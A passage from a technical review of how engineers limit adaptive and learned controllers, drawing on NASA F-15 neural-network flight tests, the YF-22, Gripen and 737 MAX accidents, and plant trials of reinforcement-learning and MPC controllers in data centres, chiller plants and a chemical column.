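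The limiter could also be too strict. With the largest failures, it sometimes disengaged the network within a few time steps of its being engaged, usually because of the pitch command. Larson and colleagues avoided this by replacing the scripted stick movements with recorded ones from a human pilot, who had compensated for the damage. The limiter's behaviour therefore depended partly on the stick inputs.

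### What happened in flight

Two pilots evaluated the network at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75. The flight computers simulated two kinds of damage. They made the aircraft less stable by changing how its canards, small surfaces ahead of the wing, responded to the angle of the airflow. They also froze the left stabilator at its normal (trim) position, or 2° or 4° away from it. The pilots rated each task on the Cooper–Harper scale, where lower ratings are better and those below 4 count as good handling.

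Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, give these ratings for holding a precise position in formation:

| Simulated damage | Pilot A, network off | Pilot A, network on | Pilot B, network off | Pilot B, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced stability | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Stabilator frozen at trim | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
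| Frozen 2° from trim | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| Frozen 4° from trim | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

With reduced stability, the network restored ratings close to those of the undamaged aircraft, but the damage was milder than the simulator had predicted, so there was little to improve. Results with the frozen stabilator were mixed. Pilot B rated roll 7 for two of the three stabilator positions because he ran into a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's own corrections keep the aircraft swinging.

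The ratings come from only two pilots, who were also learning as they flew. With the stabilator frozen at trim and the network off, Pilot A rated the aircraft 5 on one flight and 3 on the next. Bomben and colleagues suggest bringing in guest pilots who are not already used to the smaller failures.

The floating limiter did not interrupt normal flying, but it disengaged the network a few times. Bosworth, in *F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System*, attributes all the safety disengagements to very aggressive pilot inputs. The limiter therefore never had to stop the failure that engineers designed it for. The aircraft's instruments could record a flag whenever the command reached a bound, but the published flight results do not include a count of how often this happened without disengaging the network.

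Pilots tested the return to the conventional law by deliberately disengaging the research system in 3 g turns, rolls and rolling reversals, and all the transients were benign. That is encouraging, but none of these tests involved recovering from an erroneous command. Bomben and colleagues ruled out larger stabilator failures because an unplanned return to the conventional law might have jolted the aircraft too much.

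### Limits on the learning

In ordinary flying, the restrictions on learning mattered more than the floating limiter. Once the aircraft had retrimmed, the three stabilator failures had almost the same effect on small manoeuvres, so the damage alone could not explain why Pilot B had trouble with only two of them. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes put the weights recorded at the end of each formation task into a model of the aircraft and found that one weight, which fed a roll signal into the pitch correction, had reduced unwanted pitching but distorted the roll response.

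Another weight could have offset the distortion. When Bosworth and Williams-Hayes changed it from −0.15 to its limit of −0.5 in the model, the roll response returned to normal. In flight, this weight hardly moved during the task because the roll errors stayed inside its dead zone, even while the aircraft was oscillating. The dead zone was meant to stop the network from learning from trivial errors. A smaller one would help correct this problem but could make the network too sensitive.

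In typical formation flights, the weight on the pitch command also reached its limit of −0.5. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes think a wider limit might have allowed better pitch tracking.

Later flights with more severe losses of stability show why widening the network's limits would not be a simple decision. In *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, Bosworth combined flight measurements with a model of the controller to calculate the phase margin, which is the extra lag a control loop can take before it becomes unstable. For the most severe loss of stability that the team flew with the network on, the margin was 17° without the network and 46° with it. For the mildest one he analysed, the margin was 47° either way.

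However, the weights did not settle. In one test, the pilot moved the stick back and forth at increasing frequency. When he repeated the test without resetting the network, the weights continued to change, and the weight on the pitch command again reached −0.5. The aircraft now followed the desired response more closely, but it had less margin against oscillation at high frequencies. Bosworth warns that further increases in gain could eventually excite vibrations in the airframe. The flight records can't show whether or where the weight would have stopped without its limit.

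### The redesigned network

In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues trace much of the trouble to the network's inputs. One input was the PID controller's output, which came from the same error that drove the learning. The weight on that input therefore tended to grow in one direction, even when errors were small.

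Delay made this worse, because signals between the network's processor and the flight computers arrived four to five time steps (50 to 63 milliseconds) late. The delay caused tracking errors, which increased the weight and so the gain. A high enough gain caused oscillation, and the errors from the oscillation increased the weight again. The large dead zones and the weight limits had protected the first design against this growth.

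The team removed the PID output from the inputs and gave each axis a single dead zone. The roll dead zone was a rate error of 2° per second, small enough for the network to learn from errors that the old dead zones had excluded. The new network also learned more slowly during large commands, and its weights decayed over time unless errors kept them up. The team based learning in the yaw axis on the aircraft's sideslip.

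Pilots then flew the new network with the stabilator frozen at trim. When they rolled from one bank angle to another, the largest error in roll rate was about 14° per second without a network, about the same or worse with the first network, and 7° per second with the new one. The average rating for precise formation flying was best with the new network, at 3, compared with 4 without a network and 5 with the first one. Burken and colleagues caution that a definitive rating would need more data, but the roll errors were also smallest with the new network.

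The new network achieved this with much larger roll commands than the first one. A fixed clamp sized to the first network's commands might have blocked much of the improvement.

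## Accident reports on rate saturation and widened authority in aircraft

The YF-22, the JAS 39 Gripen and the Boeing 737 MAX all crashed while running hand-written rather than learned control software. The accidents are still useful evidence about limits, because investigators could compare what the pilots requested with what the control surfaces did, and could trace who had tested what beforehand. In the YF-22 and the Gripen, limits on how fast the surfaces could move helped turn ordinary corrections into violent oscillations. In the 737 MAX, engineers widened a limit during development, and the limit reset at each activation.

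### The YF-22

On 25 April 1992, a YF-22, a prototype for the F-22 fighter, made two low passes over the runway at Edwards Air Force Base for a photo session. The first was uneventful. At the end of the second, the pilot turned on the afterburner and raised the landing gear. At about 40 feet, the nose began to swing up and down, and after four or five swings the aircraft hit the runway. The pilot got out safely, but the aircraft was a total loss.

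The YF-22 is a fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers move the control surfaces in response to the stick. *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience*, from the National Academies Press, traces the accident to a sudden increase in how strongly the aircraft responded to the stick. The software switched to a more sensitive setting when the landing gear came up while thrust vectoring, the steering of the engine exhaust, was on. Engineers had tuned that setting largely for high altitude and had never analysed it for low, slow flight. The test procedures therefore required the crew to turn thrust vectoring off at low altitude, but the test team did not comply.

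With the new setting, small stick movements drove the tail surfaces almost to their maximum speed of 60° per second. The swings repeated about every 1.5 seconds, so the tail could travel at most 45° between extremes. It travelled about 40°, so it was moving at or near full speed for most of each cycle. The tail never reached the end of its range, so checking only the position limits would not have revealed a problem. Nothing had malfunctioned, although the pilot at first thought that something had failed.

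The accident review team could not reproduce the oscillation with pilots in a simulator, which makes any correction hard to test on the ground. The type had a related problem later, in September 2004, when an F/A-22 (the Air Force's name for the fighter at the time) flew through another aircraft's wake and began a growing pitch oscillation. According to FlightGlobal's *Wake turbulence led to overstressing and $3.6 million-worth of damage to airframe*, its tail surface moved at maximum rate throughout but could not stop the swings. The aircraft landed safely. The U.S. Air Force's *flight control deficiency causes Raptor damage* (2005) reports that the accident board blamed a deficiency in the control system, which had let the aircraft exceed its set limits on acceleration and angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air).

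### Why the oscillation starts suddenly

A rate limit adds hardly any lag to small commands, but the lag grows quickly once the control surface spends most of each cycle moving at that limit. The pilot sees the aircraft respond late and makes a larger correction, which increases the lag further.

The loop can therefore jump from a small movement to a large, sustained oscillation, an effect called jump resonance. In the National Academies Press chapter's example, this happens only if the pilot is already controlling the aircraft so tightly that the loop has less than 20° of phase margin. Those conditions are unusual, so a test programme can easily miss them.

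Flight tests of a backup control system for the F-14 show how a cautious test plan can miss oscillation caused by a rate limit. The backup system reduced the maximum speed of the tail surfaces from 35 to 10° per second. The engineers knew that this might cause oscillation, so the pilot approached a tanker aircraft in stages and checked the handling at each distance. The handling was good to within about five feet of the refuelling basket. When the probe made contact, the aircraft pitched so violently that it ended up above the tanker's tail, banked at 90°.

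Recordings from a later, similar incident showed why the gradual approach had given no warning. In the last few feet, the pilot stopped using the tanker as a reference and aimed at the basket, which required accuracy in inches instead of feet. His stick movements tripled in size within seconds, so the demand on the rate-limited surfaces rose suddenly even though the distance had changed gradually. Engineers who widen a process controller's limits in small steps can also get no warning if they take every step in calm operation and the first large disturbance comes later.

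A controller whose sensitivity rises with the size of its input can also make its loop suddenly start to oscillate. Suppose that the controller has a gain of 1, that the loop becomes unstable if this gain rises by 50%, and that each unit of input beyond some size *a* has three times the effect. An input of 1⅓*a* then produces an output of *a* + 3·⅓*a* = 2*a* instead of 1⅓*a*, which is 50% more and uses up the whole margin. This is an idealised version of what the change of setting did to the YF-22. A neural network's response can have similar changes in slope that nobody designed.

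### The two Gripen accidents

The first prototype of the JAS 39 Gripen crashed on 2 February 1989. The Gripen is a Swedish fighter that is aerodynamically unstable and relies on its computers to stay controllable. According to Aeroseum's *The Gripen*, the prototype was landing from its sixth flight when it began to swing violently from side to side, and the pilot tried to abandon the landing. FFV Aerotech's *Haveri med JAS 39 Gripen* (1989), a staff bulletin issued the same day, reports that the aircraft touched down, veered and flipped over. The pilot had minor injuries.

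Sarhadi lists both Gripen accidents among those in which rate saturation played a part. After the first, the manufacturer Saab and the Swedish procurement agency reorganised their safety work and clarified who was responsible for airworthiness. American experts who reviewed the project in 1993 found the take-off and landing behaviour much improved, but by then a second Gripen, flown by the same pilot, had crashed in a different kind of manoeuvre.

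SHK's *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), the official Swedish investigation, uses flight recorder data to reconstruct an accident during a flying display over central Stockholm on 8 August 1993. The pilot flew a slow, tight left turn at an average angle of attack of 21.7°, above the display limit of 20°. Beyond 20° the software stopped trimming the aircraft in roll, and because the aircraft was heavier on one side, he had to hold the stick 2° to the right to keep the bank steady.

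To level the wings, the pilot moved the stick to the right by almost the same amount as in rehearsal. Because the stick started 2° off centre, it briefly reached its maximum command, and the aircraft's roll acceleration was about 25% higher than in rehearsal. A function that kept the control surfaces away from the ends of their travel then altered their movement, which mixed some of the roll command into pitch, much as clipping one move spoiled the other product in the distillation column. The nose did not drop as he expected, so he pushed the stick further forward.

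When the pilot reversed the roll, the control surfaces reached their maximum speed. The delay between stick and response in pitch rose from less than 100 milliseconds to about 800, according to an analysis quoted in the National Academies Press chapter. He kept correcting, and after two swings he pulled the stick back sharply, just as the stabilising software, because of the delay, was moving the surfaces the same way. The nose rose so fast that the surfaces could not catch up, even with the stick fully forward. The aircraft was out of control about 2.5 seconds after he began to level the wings. He ejected unhurt. The aircraft fell on an island in the city and injured some people on the ground, most of them slightly.

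### What the engineers knew before the second crash

The Gripen had a warning light intended to make test pilots ease off when the control surfaces had been moving at full speed for some time. It came on too late for the pilot to recover. The engineers had delayed all warnings by a second to avoid false alarms, without analysing the effect on each one, and the rest of the system added about another second. A few months earlier, pilots evaluating the aircraft had called this warning a nuisance. They had noticed no loss of handling when it came on, and recommended changing its threshold or removing it.

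In Saab's own simulated landings with increasing turbulence, however, the aircraft became very hard to control once the wing surfaces spent more than about 2% of the time moving at their maximum speed. Beyond that point, pilots rated it worse than 8 on the Cooper–Harper scale, where 10 means uncontrollable. A rate limit can therefore spoil control even if it binds only a small share of the time, because it binds during the largest corrections.

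A test engineer had also made the simulated aircraft lose control with a few full stick movements. A test pilot repeated the result with more difficulty and judged the margins sufficient. The report was closed and marked "No action". A review group argued that active pilots do not move the stick in this way and that the test was a poor measure of the risk of oscillation. SHK accepts that the judgement was reasonable but thinks the finding deserved deeper analysis, given what was known about rate limits. The simulator also encouraged optimism, because all three pilots whom Saab compared moved the stick less in simulated landings than in real ones.

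The crashed aircraft also differed from the one in the tests. Engineers had checked its software version with a stick that moved 7° to each side in roll, but the aircraft had one that moved 9° and needed 20% less force. It was also more than 10% lighter than the test aircraft. The last two software versions had changed only numerical constants, so they had gone through a shortened set of tests. SHK could not determine the effect of each difference but concluded that together they had contributed. Changing a move limit also changes only a constant, and may look too small to justify repeating the tests.

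### Removing the lag

After the crash, Saab and the procurement agency planned to remove the warning delay, soften the aircraft's response, restrict flying and tighten the tests. A later software version added 11 filters in pitch, roll and yaw. According to FlightGlobal, the filters limit the stick commands when the control surfaces approach their maximum speed and eliminate the delay when the pilot rapidly reverses the stick. Saab had by then completed the first flight trials, but the article gives no measurements from them.

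Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson (1996), two Saab engineers, describe a related method that compensates for the lag added when the Gripen's software limits the speed of commands before they reach the hydraulics. Such an aircraft typically has a phase margin of 45°. By the earlier lag formula, limiting a smooth oscillating command adds enough lag to use up that margin when the command's greatest speed is 2.2 times the limit.

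If a control surface can move at no more than 60° per second and the command rises at 120° per second for a quarter of a second, to 30°, the surface reaches only 15° in that time. If the command then falls at the same rate, an ordinary limiter keeps raising the surface until it meets the command at 20°, about 0.08 seconds later. A limiter that removes this lag reverses the surface as soon as the command reverses. After less symmetrical movements, the surface may end up away from the requested position, so the software also has to correct the difference.

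Flight tests had shown some merit in such schemes by 1997, according to the National Academies Press chapter. Researchers later flew rate-limit compensators on ATTAS, a German airliner converted into a flying simulator. Sarhadi describes model-based compensators in general as successful in practice but too complex for many engineers to adopt.

Most of the documented repairs were simpler. After a C-17 transport began to roll from side to side on landing, engineers lowered the gain and removed unnecessary filters that had added lag. The Boeing 777 pitched up and down after touchdown, so engineers cut an integrator's gain at that stage of the landing from 8 to 3. Repeat tests on the runway showed much better control. The first five test pilots had all landed the 777 without trouble, so a few successful trials with different operators would not have revealed the fault.

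### The 737 MAX and a limit that started afresh

The Boeing 737 MAX's software included the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed a high angle of attack in manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS pushed the nose down by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the tail surface that sets the aircraft's trim. Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres and let it turn the stabiliser by at most 0.6° per activation. During development, Boeing extended it to lower speeds, where the stabiliser has less effect, and raised the limit to 2.5°.

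Boeing's hazard assessment had rated an unwanted activation as "major", a less serious class than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating relied on pilots countering the movement promptly. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, which investigated the October 2018 crash of a Lion Air 737 MAX, found in its 2019 final report that the simulator tests behind the assessment had never included the full 2.5° movement allowed by the larger limit.

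The limit also applied to each activation separately. If the pilots corrected the trim with the switches on the control wheel, MCAS reset. Five seconds after they released the switches, it could move the stabiliser by up to another 2.5° if the sensor still showed a high angle of attack. If the pilots reversed 1.5° after each activation, the stabiliser would reach 2.5° from its starting point the first time, 3.5° the second and 4.5° the third, although no single activation moved it more than 2.5°.

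On the Lion Air flight, a faulty sensor repeatedly activated MCAS until the pilots lost control. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019 after another false reading, and the two accidents killed 346 people. Boeing then changed the software to compare two sensors, activate only once for each high-angle event and never move the stabiliser further than the pilots could counter with the control column.

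The floating limiter on NASA's F-15 also had moving bounds, but it had a fixed outer range too. The original MCAS's only outer limit was the end of the stabiliser's travel. A process controller can have the same flaw if its range is defined relative to the setpoint at which an operator last switched it on. In the reactor example, suppose the range is 2 °C either side of a starting setpoint of 180 °C. The controller raises the setpoint to 182 °C, and the operator switches it off, lowers the setpoint to 181 °C and switches it on again. The upper limit is now 183 °C, and two more rounds like this raise it to 185 °C. Keeping the range at 178 to 182 °C after every restart prevents this.

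### From aircraft to process plants

The accidents show how limits can fail, but not how often they do. *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997), a National Academies Press report, finds rate-limited control surfaces in almost every severe oscillation, but describes confirmed incidents on fly-by-wire aircraft in service as rare. Many aircraft may have reached their rate limits without harm on flights that nobody investigated.

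Process plants are far slower than aircraft, which gives operators time that the Gripen's pilot did not have, but the lag remains. If the reactor's requested setpoint swings by 2.1 °C each way every half hour under the limit of 0.2 °C per minute, the applied setpoint lags by about 45°, or nearly four minutes. An operator could switch the controller off during the first cycle if the screen or an alarm showed the oscillation. A two-second warning delay would be harmless here, but a half-hour delay, perhaps because someone filters the signal to avoid nuisance alarms, could matter as much as the Gripen's delay did.

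In the YF-22 and Gripen accidents, a pilot was part of the control loop, and people under pressure can suddenly make much larger corrections. Saturation can also happen under automatic control, with no pilot in the loop. A 1961 NASA report quoted by Sarhadi describes an automatic yaw damper on an F-104A fighter. Its high gain drove the control surface to both its position and rate limits, which made the damper completely ineffective. Lowering the gain and doubling the surface's available speed markedly reduced the aircraft's unwanted motions. A learned policy that has come to make large, abrupt requests could cause the same problem in a plant.

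The Gripen's instability is the feature of the case that applies least to process controllers. The aircraft needed constant, fast corrections just to stay controllable. The pilot's commands and the stabilising software both relied on the limited speed of the same control surfaces, so what one used left less for the other. French engineers working on the Rafale, a comparable fighter, told SHK how they avoided this. They recorded pilots' control movements, replayed them automatically across the whole range of flight conditions and looked for every case that came near a physical limit. They then restricted the pilot's commands in software so that stabilisation always had enough authority, and accepted the loss of performance.

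Many process units settle by themselves if the controller stops moving the setpoints, so holding the last value is often a safe response to a fault. But it is not safe for a tank whose inflow and outflow differ, or for a reactor whose heat-releasing reaction speeds up as it gets hotter. In such units, a tight rate limit on a new controller can block the correction that keeps the process under control, so engineers have to reserve enough speed for that correction before they restrict anything else.

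## Plant trials of learned controllers under limits

Cooling systems suit a first trial of a learned controller on real equipment because temperatures take minutes to change and the old controller can take over again if the new one does badly. Several teams have published such trials, and a few give enough detail to show what effect the limits had.

### Random exploration inside a clamp

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial on a server floor of a large Google data centre. Dozens of air handling units blow cooled air into the aisles between the servers. Each unit has two MVs, fan speed and water valve opening. The main CVs are the air temperature in the cold aisles and the pressure difference between the cold and hot aisles. The controller was an MPC with a linear model that initially predicted no change in the CVs.

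To learn a better model, the controller moved the fans and valves at random for three hours. Every 30 seconds, each MV took a new value:

u(k+1) = clip( u(k) + v, L, H )

Here v is a random number drawn uniformly between −Δ and Δ. Like the limiter in the reactor example, the formula bounds the position and the size of each move, but it uses a random step in place of the controller's request. Lazic and colleagues based the range from L to H on historical data. Without such data, they advise starting with a conservative range and expanding it gradually. They limited the size of the moves because large changes may wear out the hardware over time. They do not publish the values of L, H or Δ.

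The move limit also determines how much of the range exploration covers. Random steps partly cancel, so after n steps an MV is typically about Δ√(n/3) from where it started, if it has not met the clamp. Over three hours, or 360 steps, that is about 11Δ. A fan limited to 1 percentage point per step would typically end up 11 points away. With a limit of a quarter of a point, it would typically end up less than 3 points away, leaving most of a 40-point range unexplored. Halving the move limit quadruples the time needed to cover the same distance. Exploration was easier on Google's floor because its regular layout let the units share model parameters, so each hour supplied data from dozens of random walks at once.

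A manipulated variable that reaches the clamp can move off it, because each step starts from the last applied value and half of the possible steps move it back inside the limits.

After the exploration, the MPC planned its moves under the same kind of limits. It wrote each planned value as

u(k+1) = clip( u(k) + Δ·tanh(z), L, H )

and searched for the best z, which could be any number. With the tanh and the clip inside the optimisation, both limits were known to the controller. Its objective contained no move suppression. It penalised errors in the CVs and the distance of each fan and valve from its minimum, which saves power and water, so only the hard limit restrained the size of the moves.

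### What narrow data leave out

Lazic and colleagues also tested models trained on less informative data. They ran the floor for about a day with each of three models. Model 1 was trained on the three hours of random exploration. Model 2 was trained on a week of records from the existing PID controllers, 56 times as much data. Model 3 was trained on three hours in which the controller always took the action its current model rated best, within a safe range.

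The table gives the average cost of power and water, in the units of the MPC's objective. It includes only periods when temperatures and pressures were close to their targets. It splits the results at an entering water temperature of 20.5 °C and a server load of 70% of the maximum.

| Conditions | Model 1 (random exploration) | Model 2 (PID records) | Model 3 (best guesses only) |
|---|---|---|---|
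| Cooler water, lower load | 84.3 | 94.4 | 99.6 |
| Warmer water, lower load | 85.8 | 93.8 | 112.7 |
| Cooler water, higher load | 142.4 | 149.4 | 178.2 |
| Warmer water, higher load | 144.6 | 148.9 | 182.1 |
| All conditions | 110.2 | 117.9 | 140.4 |

A week of good records from the reactor can be of little use for training a model. Suppose purity rises by 0.5 points for each extra degree and falls by 1 point for each unit by which the feed worsens. A perfect controller raises the setpoint by 2 °C per unit, so purity never changes. The true model and a model in which neither temperature nor feed affects purity then fit the records equally well. If the controller also adds small random moves to the setpoint, purity changes by 0.5 points per degree in response, and the second model no longer fits.

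Lazic and colleagues suspect something similar in Model 2. The PID controllers kept the temperature of the air leaving each unit a fixed amount above that of the entering water, so the model may have learned that relationship instead of the effect of the valves.

Model 3's data covered a wider range of inputs than Model 2's, but the controller using Model 3 cost the most to run. A wide range is apparently not enough if the controller bases every action on its model's current predictions. If the model wrongly predicts that extra airflow has no benefit, the controller will not add airflow, and so will not collect the data that would correct the prediction.

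A clamp causes a related loss of information. While the reactor's setpoint stays at 182 °C, the data can show how purity responds to the feed but not to temperature. Inside a narrow clamp, the setpoint still moves, but its effect is hard to tell from noise. The precision of an estimated slope grows in proportion to the spread of the MV and to the square root of the number of measurements, so a range ten times narrower needs a hundred times as much data for the same precision. Similarly, 56 times as much data can make up for a range about 7.5 times narrower, provided that each measurement adds new information, but successive readings from a steady plant add very little.

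The costs fit this explanation, but the comparison had several confounders. Model 3 ran with warmer water. Reweighting the costs to Model 1's mix of conditions changes them only to 118.0 for Model 2 and 137.1 for Model 3, which suggests that the water accounts for little of Model 3's disadvantage, though the reweighting used only four coarse categories. The gap between Models 1 and 2 is less certain. Over all the data, including periods away from the targets, the costs were 115.9, 116.6 and 139.9 for Models 1, 2 and 3, though Model 2 also held its targets least well. Each model ran for only one day, and none of the tests varied the width of the clamp.

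The trial suggests that controllers that keep learning in service should be selective about the data they learn from. Once the MPC was in control, it updated its model only when its prediction error exceeded twice the usual noise. Otherwise, hours of steady operation could have outweighed what it learned from exploration. Lazic and colleagues say that a controller in long service may need further exploration to cope with rare conditions and gradual changes in the plant.

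*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later project that met the same problem at two other sites. DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane applied RL to the chiller plants of a university campus and of a building with shops, flats and a clinic. The plants' rule-based controllers had kept many settings constant for most of the historical record, so neural networks trained on these data predicted energy use well, but their predictions depended little on the actions. This made the networks useless for choosing actions.

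The usual measure of prediction error did not reveal this, so the engineers changed one action at a time in the model, such as raising or lowering a chiller's temperature setpoint by 0.5 °F, and compared the predicted change in energy use with what they expected from experts and the data. Choosing the model's inputs by hand fixed part of the problem. The networks still failed to learn how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use, so the team dropped the rule-based controller's data and trained only on data gathered under RL control. They discarded about ten times as much data as they kept.

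### Eighty-three constraints on a chiller plant

The RL controller at these sites chose 12 settings every five minutes. Luo and colleagues publish the permitted values for one site, which few other trials do:

| Setting | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Water temperature of each of the three chillers | 40–52 °F (4–11 °C) |
| Cooling tower water temperature | 40–100 °F (4–38 °C) |
| Condenser water flow | 700–5,400 gallons per minute |
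| Pressure difference in the chilled water loop | 12.5–20 psi |
| Water temperature in free cooling | 42–52 °F (6–11 °C) |
| Number of chillers running, in each of two modes | 0–3 |
| Number of cooling towers, condenser pumps and chilled water pumps | 1–3 of each |

Each continuous setting could change only in multiples of a fixed step, up to a maximum change. Luo and colleagues do not give the step sizes. The controller generated more candidate actions close to the present setting than far from it, so that it could make fine adjustments but still evaluate a few large ones.

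Including these ranges, the controller had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on observations such as water temperatures. It could guarantee that it met the action constraints by discarding every candidate action that broke one. With coarse steps, there were about 10 million combinations of settings, which the action constraints reduced to about 100,000.

To check the observation constraints, the controller had to predict the next 15 minutes, which it did with ten neural networks. It rejected an action if their average prediction plus one standard deviation crossed the limit. For example, if the supply water must stay below 45 °F and the networks predict 44.6 °F on average, the controller allows the action when the standard deviation is 0.2 °F but rejects it when the standard deviation is 0.5 °F, because the sum is then 45.1 °F. The controller therefore permits fewer actions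 where the predictions vary more, which tends to happen where data are scarce.

This caution can keep data scarce. The controller explored in 5% of its decisions, favouring actions that looked promising but uncertain. However, it applied the constraints first. If the networks' predictions of whether an action was safe differed too much, the controller could not try it, and any data to resolve the difference had to come from similar actions.

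The building management system ran its own safety checks on the controller's actions and could alter them before passing them to the equipment. Training a model on the plant's records therefore requires the applied settings, not the requested ones.

Some restrictions depended on the weather. In cold enough weather, one of these plants can use free cooling, which cools its water without running the chillers' compressors. Free cooling and compressor cooling have different settings and constraints. One controller handled both modes by always producing settings for both, and the plant ignored those that did not apply.

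To avoid wear, a chiller was not to switch on and off more than once every two hours. A chiller should therefore be turned off only if the remaining ones can carry the load for that long, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. So the engineers used hand-written rules to choose how many chillers to run, and the learned part chose the remaining settings.

### When no action satisfies every limit

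In some five-minute intervals, the controller had no permitted action. Luo and colleagues trace this to conflicts between constraints that the facility managers had written down for the first time. The managers could easily judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every rule in advance. Some rules were also complicated. One upper temperature limit depended on six other quantities, some of them measurements and others values the managers could change.

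Sensible limits can conflict. Suppose two chillers must run and each needs at least 1,200 gallons of condenser water per minute, but one pump delivers at most 2,000 and a second pump may not start for another hour. No action satisfies all of these limits. A move limit can cause the same problem temporarily. If both pumps are running but the flow is 1,500 gallons per minute and may rise by only 500 per interval, the controller cannot start the second chiller and supply the required 2,400 in the same interval.

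When this happened, the learned controller handed control back to the rule-based system, and a building operator had to flip a switch to restore it. This response is safe, but a handover is also a sign that someone should check the constraints.

Limits that were merely too tight were harder to notice, because the controller kept running. The engineers found them by regularly comparing its decisions with those of the rule-based controller. Several times, the rule-based controller had taken an action that the learned controller would also have taken if the constraints had allowed it. The engineers could tell because the method rates every candidate action, including forbidden ones. A policy network that outputs a single action does not provide these ratings. The engineers worked with Trane to relax the constraints, but the published account does not specify which ones or by how much.

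Some observation constraints were so tight that both controllers broke them, which suggests that the plant had never met them in normal operation.

A limit on a CV can be more useful than the same limit on an MV. In one example, the supply water had to stay at or below 45 °F. A sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the supply sensor, so a chiller setpoint of 45 °F produced water at 43 °F and wasted energy. The controller learned to set 47 °F, which brought the supply to exactly 45 °F. A clamp of 45 °F on the chiller's setpoint would have prevented this correction. But if a technician recalibrated the faulty sensor, a setpoint of 47 °F would produce water at about 47 °F, 2 °F above the limit, until the controller adjusted.

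### Savings on alternate days

Weather and occupancy affect a building's energy use so much that comparing one period with another can mislead. Google's server-floor trial had compared one day of MPC with a week of PID control and corrected for water temperature and load afterwards. Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the learned and rule-based controllers for three months at each site. They discarded the first two hours after each switch so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's result, and they compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and load.

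The learned controller used about 9% less energy than the rule-based controller at the university and 13% less at the mixed-use building. It generally met the observation constraints about as well as the rule-based controller did. The engineers had tuned the rule-based controller before the trial, so it was probably better than the one at an average plant.

The savings were larger in cool weather and at low load. Luo and colleagues suggest that on hot, busy days the equipment was already running near its maximum capacity, which left little to optimise. This physical limit applies to any controller, and widening the software limits would not remove it.

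The design compares two complete systems fairly but cannot isolate the effect of the limits. The savings grew over time, and Luo and colleagues offer three possible reasons: more data, software fixes and autumn weather. The relaxed constraints are a fourth possible reason. To test each change separately, the team would have had to run two versions side by side for long enough to meet the same range of weather, and they did not have time. They also did not report how often each constraint changed the controller's choice. The 13% saving under 83 constraints therefore shows that the combination worked, but an engineer cannot tell from it how much the constraints reduced the saving or what the controller would have done without them.

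The earlier system from which this controller was developed raises the same difficulty. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that a learned controller cut the energy needed per unit of cooling in Google's data centres by 12% at launch and by about 30% after nine months. Google had confined it to a narrow operating regime for safety, accepting smaller savings, and planned to expand the boundaries later. Gamble and Gao credit the improvement to more data. They give no numerical boundaries or dates for any widening, and they measure the savings against historical performance rather than a controller running at the same time.

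### A distillation column in routine service

The longest of these trials took place at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, in a distillation column. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and recover as much waste heat as possible, because neither the basic loops nor the plant's existing advanced control could do this. An RL controller from the automation supplier Yokogawa controlled the valves for 35 days in January and February 2022. After almost a year of further operation, Yokogawa (2023) announced the controller's official adoption.

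According to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article in Control Global, the 35-day run needed no manual takeover and produced no off-specification product. Over the following year, the controller handled seasonal temperature changes of about 40 °C and used about 40% less steam than manual control. It has run for more than four years.

The controller acted within what the article calls rule-based limits, with the existing alarms and interlocks still active. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* adds that the controller keeps the level within 5% of its target, which is a tolerance on the CV, and that the plant hopes to reach 2%. Neither account gives the valves' range, the largest permitted move, whether or how engineers widened the limits, or how often a limit took effect, so a reader cannot tell whether the controller normally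 stayed well inside its limits or relied on them.

Even with the limits in place, the controller moved the valves in ways the operators had not thought of, and several times during the 35 days they telephoned a manager to ask whether they could stop it. Each valve position might have been acceptable on its own, but the combination of movements surprised them, and a range clamp on each valve does not restrict such combinations.

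ENEOS's policy learned in a simulator built from plant data. Before it controlled the plant directly, operators reviewed its suggestions for six months and entered the ones they accepted by hand. Their judgement was in effect another limit, which could reject a strange combination of moves. The plant results from those months therefore cover only suggestions that an operator had found reasonable.

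Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, describe a similar arrangement for a data centre's cooling system. A simulator continually updated from the plant's sensors tests each policy in advance, and experts check the result. They report energy savings of up to 4.09% over conventional control, without breaching the data centre's service commitments. Such a simulator could also predict what a policy would do under wider limits, but only to the extent that its model is accurate there.

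### A heating network with fixed choices

A trial at a research factory in Darmstadt shows that a plant's behaviour can differ greatly from a simulator's forecast, even when the policy trains under the same restrictions it later works under. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* describes the factory's heating network, which has a boiler, heat storage and two units that generate both heat and electricity.

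Besides limiting each energy converter to off or one of two preset setpoints, the researchers imposed two further restrictions. Once the policy had started a heat-and-power unit, it could not switch the unit off for three hours, or 60 decisions. The policy received each unit's running time as an input, so it could account for this limit. If the temperature in the middle of a buffer tank left the range of 45 to 85 °C (or 40 to 85 °C when the network only heated the building), the old rule-based controller took over until the temperature returned to that range.

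| | Rules, simulated (90 days) | Policy, simulated (90 days) | Rules, real (3 days) | Policy, real (3 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
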